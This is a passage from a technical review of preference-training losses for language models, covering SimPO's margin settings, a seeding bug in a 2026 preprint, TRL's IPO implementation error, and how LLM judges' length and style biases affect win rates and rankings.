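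Gorbatovski and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion about robustness. When they plotted scores against the ratio of learning rate to $\beta$, losses with a reference policy were generally more stable than those without one. Both findings can be true, since each concerns a particular range of settings on a particular task. Ahrabian and colleagues used one model, one training set and one fairly old reward model, so their preference for SimPO as a starting point may not carry over to other tasks.

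The best settings also vary widely between tasks. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches, DPO's best $\beta$ rose from 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback to 0.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics, while ORPO's fell from 0.5 to 0.001. No single default would have worked well for either loss in both cases.

### Twenty variants at fixed settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, ran every method in one codebase at fixed settings, without tuning each variant, and used about 235 GPU-hours in total. The main experiment compared DPO with 19 other losses on Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, with five runs of each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the GSM8K training problems, and the test was accuracy on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems.

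| Variant | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were really equal. Researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as significant, but that rule produces false alarms when they run many tests. If all 19 variants were equal to DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 62% ($1 - 0.95^{19}$). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/19 = 0.0026$. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests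 are independent.

By this standard, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss function, which changes accuracy by about one point, is "the wrong axis" for improvement, and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

### Why a null result is not a tie

The corrected test reduces false positives but also makes real differences harder to detect. For example, the usual 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Correcting for 19 comparisons widens it to about −2 to +10 points. The wider interval includes zero, but also an improvement larger than most of the gains in this literature.

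Li states that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. In a standard two-sample test, that chance is only about 20% at the ordinary significance threshold and about 2% at the corrected one. An 80% chance at the corrected threshold requires a difference of about 3.4 standard deviations, which is nearly 8 points given how much DPO's accuracy varied between runs. The experiment could therefore detect SimPO's 11.5-point deficit but would usually miss a 4-point gain.

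Showing that two methods are equal requires a different test. Researchers have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction. To have an 80% chance of showing that a variant is within one point of DPO, they would need roughly 90 runs of each method, assuming that the two are truly equal and that both vary as much as DPO did here.

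Other results in the preprint suggest that some of the differences are real. After fixing a bug in how the code set random seeds, Li retrained 1.5B-parameter models with five methods, using three seeds per method. IPO's accuracy was between 52.0% and 52.5%, and DPO's was between 48.2% and 49.6%. IPO's average lead of 3.2 points is close to its 2.6-point lead in the larger experiment and well above the one point that Li attributes to the choice of loss.

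ORPO's lead could also be real but come from its supervised term rather than its preference term. In the retrained runs, plain supervised training on correct solutions reached 54.4%, higher than any preference loss. ORPO, one of the few variants with a supervised term, came close to that score. On UltraFeedback, however, the same term had hurt ORPO badly. The two experiments differ in model, data and task, so it is hard to tell which difference determines whether the term helps.

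Li argues that tuning each variant would be unlikely to change the overall conclusion. That is hard to accept given the gains Gorbatovski and colleagues got from changing $\beta$ alone, including 43 points for ASFT on summarization. Comparing losses at fixed settings is a fair test of how they perform at those settings, but it cannot show how well each loss can perform when tuned.

### SimPO's target margin

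SimPO is the clearest case of a mismatch with published hyperparameters. Li writes that the variants used their published defaults, but lists $\beta = 0.1$ for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. The documentation for PyTorch's implementation gives the same typical range, with a default of 2.0. Li's $\gamma$ of 0.5 is within the range that Meng and colleagues recommend.

The two settings work together. In SimPO's loss, the quantity inside the logistic function is

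$$\beta\,\Delta - \gamma, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

It reaches zero when the gap in average log-probability, $\Delta$, equals $\gamma/\beta$. The gap is measured in nats per token, and a gap of one means that the chosen response's tokens are on average $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as the rejected one's.

| Source of the settings | β | γ | Target gap, nats per token | Ratio of average token probabilities |
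|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, recommended | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 0.75 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, recommended | 1.0 to 1.5 | About 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2.2 to 3.3 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, best for Llama 8B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, best for Qwen 7B on mathematics | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, best for Qwen 14B on mathematics | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
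| Li | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 148 |

Li's target is about 7 to 25 times the recommended one. Since no probability exceeds 1, the model could meet Li's target only by giving the rejected response's tokens an average probability (geometric mean) below 0.7%. These rejected responses are the model's own attempts at school mathematics, and they share most of their wording with correct ones.

The target affects training even if the model never reaches it. The loss weights each pair's update by $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$, apart from a constant factor. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, this weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 as the gap grows from 0 to 1 nat, so training concentrates on pairs the model has not yet separated. With Li's settings, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, so updates continue almost unchanged on pairs the model already separates well. The small $\beta$ also shrinks every update by a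 constant factor, but Li's optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels such factors.

Meng and colleagues found that raising the margin $\gamma$ kept improving how often the model ranked held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger margins also lowered the probability of the chosen responses, which the researchers suggest can eventually cause the model to degenerate.

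A fair comparison of DPO and SimPO needs different values of $\beta$, because DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a difference in total log-ratios, while SimPO multiplies it by a difference in average log-probability per token. For responses of 100 tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.1 in DPO has about the same scale as a $\beta$ of 10 in SimPO. This is roughly in line with the best value of 20 that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for SimPO on mathematics.

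The 11.5-point deficit therefore shows that SimPO does badly at one unusual setting. Li did not run SimPO at 1.5B with the recommended values, so it is unknown whether the margin caused the whole deficit. That rerun would take little compute, since each training run at this size took 14 to 27 minutes on one GPU.

### The change of ranking at 7 billion parameters

Li also finds that the ranking of methods changes with model size. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for four sizes of Qwen 2.5.

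| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO was last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B, while SFT fell from the top at 1.5B and 3B to the bottom at 7B. (The low scores at 3B are mostly due to answers in the wrong format.) Li attributes the reversal to scale and recommends SimPO for models of 7B or larger.

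The training method also changed at 7B. Training updated all the weights of the smaller models, but the 7B model used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. To separate the effects of model size and training method, Li repeated the 3B runs with LoRA, and SimPO again scored 6.9%. This is evidence that LoRA alone does not fix SimPO's low score. Li could not test full training at 7B because it did not fit on the available hardware, so LoRA might still have helped only the larger model.

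The ranking may also have reversed because the best settings differ by model size. The preprint lists only one $\beta$ and one $\gamma$ for SimPO, without separate values by size, and a margin that damages a 1.5B model may be harmless in a 7B model that LoRA changes only slightly. The reversal would then reflect these particular settings, and only a hyperparameter search at both sizes could distinguish this from a property of the loss.

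SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B is also small, at two percentage points, or 26 of the 1,319 test problems, and it depends on how strictly the scoring program checks answer format. The methods hardly differed on Li's other benchmarks. On MATH, a harder benchmark with 5,000 problems, five methods trained at 1.5B scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so SimPO's rise to second place there could easily be due to chance.

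Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss in their mathematics runs, which makes those runs a better guide for larger models. They used the base versions of Qwen 2.5 and different preference data, and for SimPO they searched over $\gamma$ as well as $\beta$ and the learning rate. On GSM8K, DPO scored 83.0% at 7B and 87.3% at 14B, compared with 78.9% and 85.9% for SimPO.

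## Reproductions and implementation errors

Two teams can use the same loss, data and hyperparameters and still get different results, because their code differs in details that papers rarely report, such as how it combines the log-probabilities of a response's tokens or shuffles the data. A different judge or starting model can raise or lower every method's score together, so a change in scores alone is often harmless. It is more serious if the ranking of the methods changes, because the comparison's conclusion then depended on the code.

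### Summing or averaging in IPO

Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used open-source preference-training library TRL, published a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO in January 2024. The instructions for repeating it, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, list ten values of $\beta$ for each loss (0.01, then 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1) at a fixed learning rate, for a total of 60 runs across two models.

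IPO initially performed worse than DPO. The team then learned that TRL's IPO code mistakenly summed the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of averaging them. After rerunning the experiments with averaging, the team reported that IPO performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO.

For example, suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and $\beta = 0.1$, where $\beta$ is TRL's symbol for the KL penalty strength, written $\tau$ in the IPO formula. IPO's target for the gap between the two log-ratios is then $1/(2\beta) = 5$. If training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by $d$ and lowers that of every rejected token by $d$, the gap is $20d + 100d = 120d$ with summing and $2d$ with averaging.

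| Change per token, $d$ | Summed gap | Summed loss | Averaged gap | Averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 0.02 | 24.8 |
| 0.042 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.08 | 24.2 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 49.0 | 0.2 | 23.0 |
| 2.5 | 300 | 87,025 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

With summing, the loss reaches zero when each token's probability has changed by about 4%, so the policy barely moves. If the policy moves further, the squared loss pulls it back, which DPO's loss would not do on a pair like this one. With averaging, each chosen token would have to become 12 times as probable for the loss to reach zero. That is impossible for any token whose probability is already above 8%, so the loss keeps pushing the probabilities of the two responses apart.

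In this example, where the mean length of the two responses is 60 tokens, averaging with a given $\beta$ sets the same target for $d$ as summing with a $\beta$ 60 times smaller. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, found a shift of similar size when they trained Llama 2 7B on Reddit summaries. With averaging, the best $\beta$ rose from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO and from 0.1 to 3 for DPO. They describe the increase as tenfold in the main text, but the values in their appendix show a thirtyfold increase, which is closer to the summaries' length of about 35 to 70 tokens.

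Summed and averaged IPO reached similar rewards when each used its own best $\beta$. The error in TRL may therefore have acted mainly like a badly chosen $\beta$. The lowest value Hugging Face tried, 0.01, was the best for summed IPO on short summaries. Chat responses are often several times longer, so their best value was probably below the range the team searched. Trying lower values might have improved IPO's rank without any change to the code.

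It is debatable whether summing was an error at all. The published IPO formula uses the log-probability of a whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. Grinsztajn and colleagues, who include IPO's first author, point out that the original paper tested IPO only on bandits, simple choice problems without text, and did not discuss averaging. Averaging also changes the optimum. If $R$ is the reward and $c$ is a constant for the prompt, the optimal log-ratios are

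$$h_{\text{sum}}(y) = \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} + c, \qquad h_{\text{avg}}(y) = |y|\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} + c\right)$$

Standard DPO has the usual RLHF optimum. Averaged DPO solves a different problem, in which the reference policy is length-normalized before the reward is applied and the normalization is then reversed. The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum therefore does not cover averaged DPO.

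Users could easily run the wrong version without knowing it. Argilla's tutorial series *RLHF and alternatives* told readers to install TRL's development version for IPO because of a "discrepancy", presumably this one. The description of IPO in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation still does not mention averaging, and Li's 2026 preprint writes the loss with whole-response log-probabilities. Scores for "IPO" in different papers may therefore come from different losses.

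### OpenAI's summarization results

PPO has many more settings than an offline loss, and Xu and colleagues showed how much tuning can change its scores. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts and recorded more than 20 details of the code. They trained Pythia models at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds per size. OpenAI had searched for a separate learning rate for each training stage, but Huang and colleagues used the same one throughout.

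The reproduction found, as OpenAI had, that larger models benefit more. GPT-3.5, the judge, rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model released by OpenAI. Because the models and the judge differed from OpenAI's, the reproduction confirms the trend but not OpenAI's exact scores.

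Several of the details concern the token that marks the end of a text:

- **Padding.** Code adds filler tokens to bring the responses in a batch to equal length, and many developers reuse the end-of-text token for this. If the code then ignores every filler token when it computes the SFT loss, it also ignores the real end of each summary, and the model never learns to stop. TRL's DPO trainer also reuses this token when a model has no padding token, which is harmless if the code identifies padding by its position.
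- **Scoring.** The reward model learns to score a summary only at its end-of-text token, and its outputs elsewhere are meaningless and almost always negative. In one example, the score was 0.65 at the end and −1.83 two tokens earlier. Huang and colleagues gave any summary without an end-of-text token a fixed reward of −1, which also discourages long summaries.

They also turned off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. PPO compares a response's probability before and after an update, and dropout can make these probabilities differ even when the model has not changed.

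Other details are hard to recover from a paper. OpenAI's paper gives $1/(d+1)$ for the spread of the reward model's initial last-layer weights, where $d$ is the width of the network, but its code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. Huang and colleagues call the paper's value a typo, but the two agree if the paper's value is a variance and the code's is a standard deviation.

The study gives reasons for most of these choices but measures the effect of only one, reward whitening, which divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. Whitening lowered the win rate and made summaries shorter, but models trained with and without it did about equally well on summaries of similar length. The judge tended to favor longer summaries, so the overall win rate fell largely because the summaries were shorter.

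Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed even though they used the same code and settings as the other runs at that size. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85. They earned higher rewards than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. Someone who trained only one model of this size could have concluded either that PPO works or that it fails, depending on the run.

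Huang and colleagues also trained DPO on the same preference pairs in the same order. Its implicit reward was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on held-out pairs at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' results and is evidence that the two losses do not produce the same reward in practice. However, Huang and colleagues had not tuned the learning rate for DPO, which may explain part of the difference.

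### SimPO in shared code

Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced SimPO's lead over DPO with Llama 3.1 8B, but not the size of that lead. Li found the opposite ranking at 1.5 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence because the target margin was unusual. Differences in shared code and settings can also distort such comparisons.

A poor learning rate for DPO can make a new loss look better by comparison than it is. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that DPO came out in May 2023 but that people took until about the fall to find data and settings that made it work. In his earlier Interconnects article, *RLHF progress*, he called the right learning rate a necessary part of scaling DPO.

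The name of a library option can also mislead. Someone who chose TRL's "sigmoid_norm" loss to reproduce SimPO would be testing a different loss. Hugging Face's documentation credits it to the SimPO paper, but it is the loss that Ahrabian and colleagues call LN-DPO, which, unlike SimPO, keeps the reference policy. In a comment on BrownianNotion's proposed change to TRL, *Add length normalization option to DPO Trainer*, a reviewer identifies the Tülu 3 paper as the main source for this kind of loss and notes that SimPO is listed separately under CPO (here Contrastive Preference Optimization, not Yang and colleagues' method).

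Two libraries do not always provide independent checks. According to PyTorch's documentation, its SimPO code is based on TRL's, so an error in TRL's code could appear in both.

Text formatting may also cause results to differ. Chat models expect a template of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. TRL adds the template automatically when the data are stored as conversations, but not when they are stored as plain text. The same preference pairs can therefore produce different token sequences, and a model trained with one format may do worse when a benchmark uses another. Copying the learning rate and $\beta$ from the SimPO paper would not reveal this difference.

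### Different seeds, identical runs

Li found that many of the repeated runs in the 2026 preprint were exact copies. Researchers repeat a run with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the training data, to estimate how much of a difference between methods is due to chance.

The cause was how Li's code seeded DistributedSampler, the PyTorch component that shuffles the data and divides them among processors. The sampler has its own seed, 0 by default, because all the processors must use the same shuffle. The code set a different seed for each run but never passed it to the sampler, so every run started from the same model and trained on the same data in the same order. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K with all three seeds.

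After fixing the code, Li retrained five methods at this size with three seeds each.

| Method | Before the fix | Mean after the fix | Range after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66% | 54.36% | 53.90–55.19% |
| IPO | 52.39% | 52.24% | 52.01–52.54% |
| KTO | 51.71% | 51.15% | 48.90–53.22% |
| DPO | 51.18% | 49.08% | 48.22–49.58% |
| SimPO | 43.44% | 38.67% | 36.85–41.09% |

The ranking stayed the same, but DPO's score fell by 2.1 points and SimPO's by 4.8. Both had scored higher with the faulty sampler than in any of their new runs.

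Copied runs make a significance test meaningless, because the test divides the difference between two methods by an estimate of its random error, and that estimate is zero if all the runs of each method are identical. Before the fix, KTO's lead of 0.53 points over DPO would have looked certain. After it, the lead grew to 2.07 points, but KTO's runs varied so much that an ordinary two-sample test on the new scores gives a p-value of about 0.24.

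Even the corrected error bars are somewhat too small. Li computes DPO's standard deviation by dividing by the number of runs, which gives 0.61 points. The usual sample estimate divides by one less than that and gives 0.75.

### Which of Li's results the fault affects

The repeats at 3 billion parameters were less thorough. Li reports two seeds for DPO and one each for SFT, KTO and SimPO. The seed 42 scores, 16.45% for DPO and 6.90% for SimPO, are identical to those from before the fix. At 1.5 billion parameters, every method's score for that seed changed after the fix, so the two 3-billion-parameter scores may come from the original runs. Li also writes that SimPO stays below the starting model at 3 billion parameters regardless of the seed, but this cannot be established from one seed.

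Li reports no repeats at 0.5 or 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter experiments used two seeds per method, but the published spread is 0.0 for SFT, DPO and SimPO, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at that size comes from one distinct run of each. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO's score changed by about two points when only the data order changed.

It is unclear whether the fault also affected the 100-run comparison of DPO with 19 variants. Li writes that 12 of the 20 methods finished training with byte-identical losses across all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler. But the published accuracies vary for every method, with standard deviations between 0.60 and 5.13 points. Identical models should have given nearly identical answers, because the evaluation always picked the most likely next token.

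The average accuracies suggest that at least some of these runs used different data orders. DPO averaged 49.76% in the 100-run comparison, closer to its 49.08% after the fix than to the 51.18% it scored in every run before it. SimPO averaged 38.23%, close to its 38.67% after the fix and far from its earlier 43.44%. These averages do not explain the identical losses, and the preprint does not name the 12 methods. If DPO was one of them and its five runs were copies, all 19 significance tests would be invalid, since each compares a variant with DPO.

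In both the repeated runs and the 100-run comparison, SimPO was far behind DPO, while IPO and KTO were ahead of DPO. Li did not repeat the runs for the other 16 variants, including ORPO.

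## How judges and benchmarks affect the rankings

Most of the win rates in these comparisons come from a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The choice of judge, its instructions and the number of prompts all affect a method's score, and many differences between methods are small enough that these choices can change the ranking. Tests with known answers need no judge, but they depend on a program that finds the answer in the model's text.

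### From a judge's choices to a win rate

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 fixed instructions. The tested model answers each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The judge outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. If models trained with two different preference losses score 28% and 27%, each has been compared with GPT-4 Turbo, not with the other.

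Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length can change these scores. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against its own ordinary answers. When they asked it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

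Here $\theta$ measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the effect of length. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero.

Suppose $\theta = -1$, $\phi = 0.6$, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds $0.6 \times 0.76 = 0.46$, so the predicted win rate is 37%. Removing the term lowers it to 27%. Because tanh levels off, an answer two standard deviations longer than the baseline's would raise the uncorrected rate only to 40%.

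With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same three prompts. The correction also reordered the leaderboard. A DPO-trained Mistral model, whose answers were nearly twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for this improvement was 0.07.

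Length control assumes that length should not count. If an answer is longer because it covers something the baseline missed, the regression may remove some of the credit it deserves. The correction can also be manipulated. When most of GPT-4's answers were cut to a few characters, it scored 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with a simple version of it. The published version limits the size of $\phi$, which reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2%.

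Arena-Hard uses fewer and harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 of about 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries, using GPT-4 Turbo to find specific, technically demanding ones. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo by default, writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with that of an older GPT-4. It rates the pair on a five-point scale, in which a heavy loss counts for more than a narrow one, and repeats the comparison with the answers swapped. The Bradley-Terry model, here applied to whole models instead of responses, converts the 1,000 ratings into a win rate.

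The original Arena-Hard score has no length correction. Li and colleagues later added an optional one that also covers headings, bold text and lists. They tested it on Llama 3.1 70B with several system prompts. A prompt asking for more detail raised the uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5. With the correction, the detailed version scored lower than the ordinary one, at 39.8 compared with 41.7.

### How DPO learns to write longer answers

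Judges' preference for longer answers matters more because training methods differ in the length of the answers they produce. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF wrote answers about twice as long as those in its training data. The chosen responses in that dataset average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7.

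The small difference in the data does not seem to explain this by itself. DPO's implicit reward had little correlation with length on the stored responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the trained policy's own answers. The policy had apparently extended a weak pattern to lengths that were rare in the data, much as a policy trained with PPO can exploit errors in a separate reward model.

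Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, subtracts $\alpha$ times the length from the reward in the KL-regularized objective. The same derivation as for DPO then gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)] + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

If the chosen response is longer, the added term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. At the optimum, each extra token multiplies a response's probability by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, ten extra tokens reduce that probability to 37% of what it would otherwise be.

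GPT-4 judged answers to 256 prompts per dataset. R-DPO's answers were much shorter than DPO's, and its win rate was not significantly different. R-DPO's advantage was clearer at equal length. A length-regularized model with a low $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, and its win rate was nearly 20 points higher on dialogue and 15 on summarization.

Length also affected how soon training seemed finished. Ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate on dialogue within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The regularized run kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for length and then fails to learn subtler features. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly reports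 better performance from a modified DPO whose answers are 10% to 40% shorter.

These differences can favor one loss over another. In Ahrabian and colleagues' tests, SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's, so a judge that rewards length would tend to underrate SimPO.

### Style and correctness

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) asked judges to rate Arena-Hard answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict, and told them not to favor longer answers. Across the models tested, the style score's correlation with the overall score averaged 0.999 over four judges. The correlation was 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

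This does not prove that style determined the verdicts, because the judge gave all its ratings in one reply and a good overall impression could have raised several of them together. In a separate analysis of one judge's ratings, Feuer and colleagues found that correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together.

Their experiments with rewritten answers are better evidence. Each rewrite changed one model's answers in a single respect. A sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96% and extreme concision by 63%, but introducing a factual error into every answer lowered it by only 13%. The size of this contrast depends on how the answers were rewritten. In the published example, the error is one reversed sentence in a long answer, while the concise version leaves out explanations that a user might want. Not every superficial change helped, since adding references to the answers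 cut the score by almost half.

Feuer and colleagues also scored models trained with five preference methods on both Arena-Hard and tests with known answers. All the models started from Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on UltraChat.

| Method | Arena-Hard | Instruction following | World knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 15.7 | 38.6 | 21.3 | 48.5 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 39.4 | 21.4 | 46.8 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 39.6 | 21.7 | 47.4 |
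| ORPO | 11.5 | 42.9 | 23.6 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 42.4 | 22.1 | 47.4 |

The Arena-Hard ranking is nearly the reverse of the rankings on instruction following and world knowledge, with a rank correlation of −0.9 in both cases. Comparable instruction-following scores in the study have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the order in that column could be due to chance. The margin for world knowledge is only about 0.5 points, and ORPO's 2.3-point lead over IPO is well outside it. Feuer and colleagues used publicly released models where they could, so the methods may not have been tuned equally. The table is therefore weak evidence about which loss is best, though it does give good evidence that the ranking can depend on the test.

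### The same models with different judges

Dubois and colleagues had three judges score the same models against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4, June 2023 version | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

The order is the same in every row, but the gaps vary. Claude 3 Opus leads Mistral Large by 15.1 points when Claude is the judge and by 2.0 when Mistral is. The researchers attribute this kind of difference to judges favoring their own answers.

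The choice of judge also changes the order when more models are compared. Li and colleagues ranked 20 chat models on Arena-Hard with four judges and compared each ranking with the one from human votes. The rank correlation was 95% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 93% with GPT-4 Turbo, 77% with Claude 3 Opus and 71% with Llama 3 70B. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini raised the correlation to 97%.

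The models in these tests came from different developers and varied widely in quality. Models that share a starting point and differ only in the training loss should be harder to rank consistently. Consistent with this, GRPO lost its Arena-Hard lead when Lanchantin and colleagues swapped judges, and the winner between DPO and PPO changed when Rafailov and colleagues reworded GPT-4's prompt.

All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less biased. But published rankings of preference losses mostly rely on judges from the same period. Even Gorbatovski and colleagues, writing in 2026, used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o for their summarization results.

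### Random errors and small gaps

A judge that makes random mistakes causes a different problem from one with a preference for length. If it is right with probability $a$ and the true win rate is $w$, the expected result is

$$a w + (1-a)(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Spangher and colleagues rated their judge as 70% accurate ($a = 0.7$), so every measured lead is $2a - 1 = 0.4$ times its true size. A true win rate of 60% appears as 54%. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a result of 54% is hard to distinguish from a tie. With 500 prompts, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

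Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts because a power calculation gave them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That chance is about right if the true win rate is 60% and the judge is always correct. If the judge is correct only 70% of the time, the chance falls to about 20%, and restoring it to 80% would take roughly 1,200 prompts.

Random errors can't fully explain their results, though. With $a = 0.7$, even a method that always wins should score only 70%. GRPO scored 75% on summarization, and DPO's 69% would correspond to a true win rate of 97.5%. The judge was probably more accurate on these comparisons than on the ones used to measure its accuracy, or its errors systematically favored the trained models. Using more prompts would reduce random error but not systematic bias.

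When two methods have separate win rates, the uncertainty in the gap between the rates depends on the uncertainty in both. The standard errors below treat each prompt as an independent yes-or-no vote.

| Comparison | Prompts | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO over DPO, summarization (Spangher and colleagues) | 200 | 6 | 4.5 |
| DPO over PPO, summarization (Spangher and colleagues) | 200 | 11 | 4.8 |
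| ORPO over DPO, AlpacaEval 2 (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 805 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| SimPO over DPO, Arena-Hard (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 500 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SimPO over DPO, AlpacaEval 2 (Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B) | 805 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| SimPO over DPO, Arena-Hard (Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B) | 500 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| GRPO over online DPO, Arena-Hard (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 500 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

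A gap usually needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By that rule, the table gives no good reason to rank ORPO or SimPO above DPO after equal tuning, or GRPO above DPO. SimPO's original lead on Arena-Hard and DPO's lead over PPO both pass.

The error estimates for AlpacaEval 2 are probably too high, because its judge outputs probabilities, which vary less than votes. For an SFT model with a score of 6.7%, Gorbatovski and colleagues report a standard error of 0.43, about half the value from the voting formula. Halving the AlpacaEval errors in the table would make SimPO's 3.8-point lead clearly significant, but not ORPO's 1.5-point lead. None of these error estimates includes the variation between training runs.

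MT-Bench, an older benchmark in which a judge scores answers out of 10, is even worse at separating similar methods. Li and colleagues found that it gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 22.6% of pairs among their 20 models, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard. Yet *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses it to rank ten preference methods whose average scores across four models all lie between 8.78 and 9.18. DPO scores 9.05 and SimPO 8.98.

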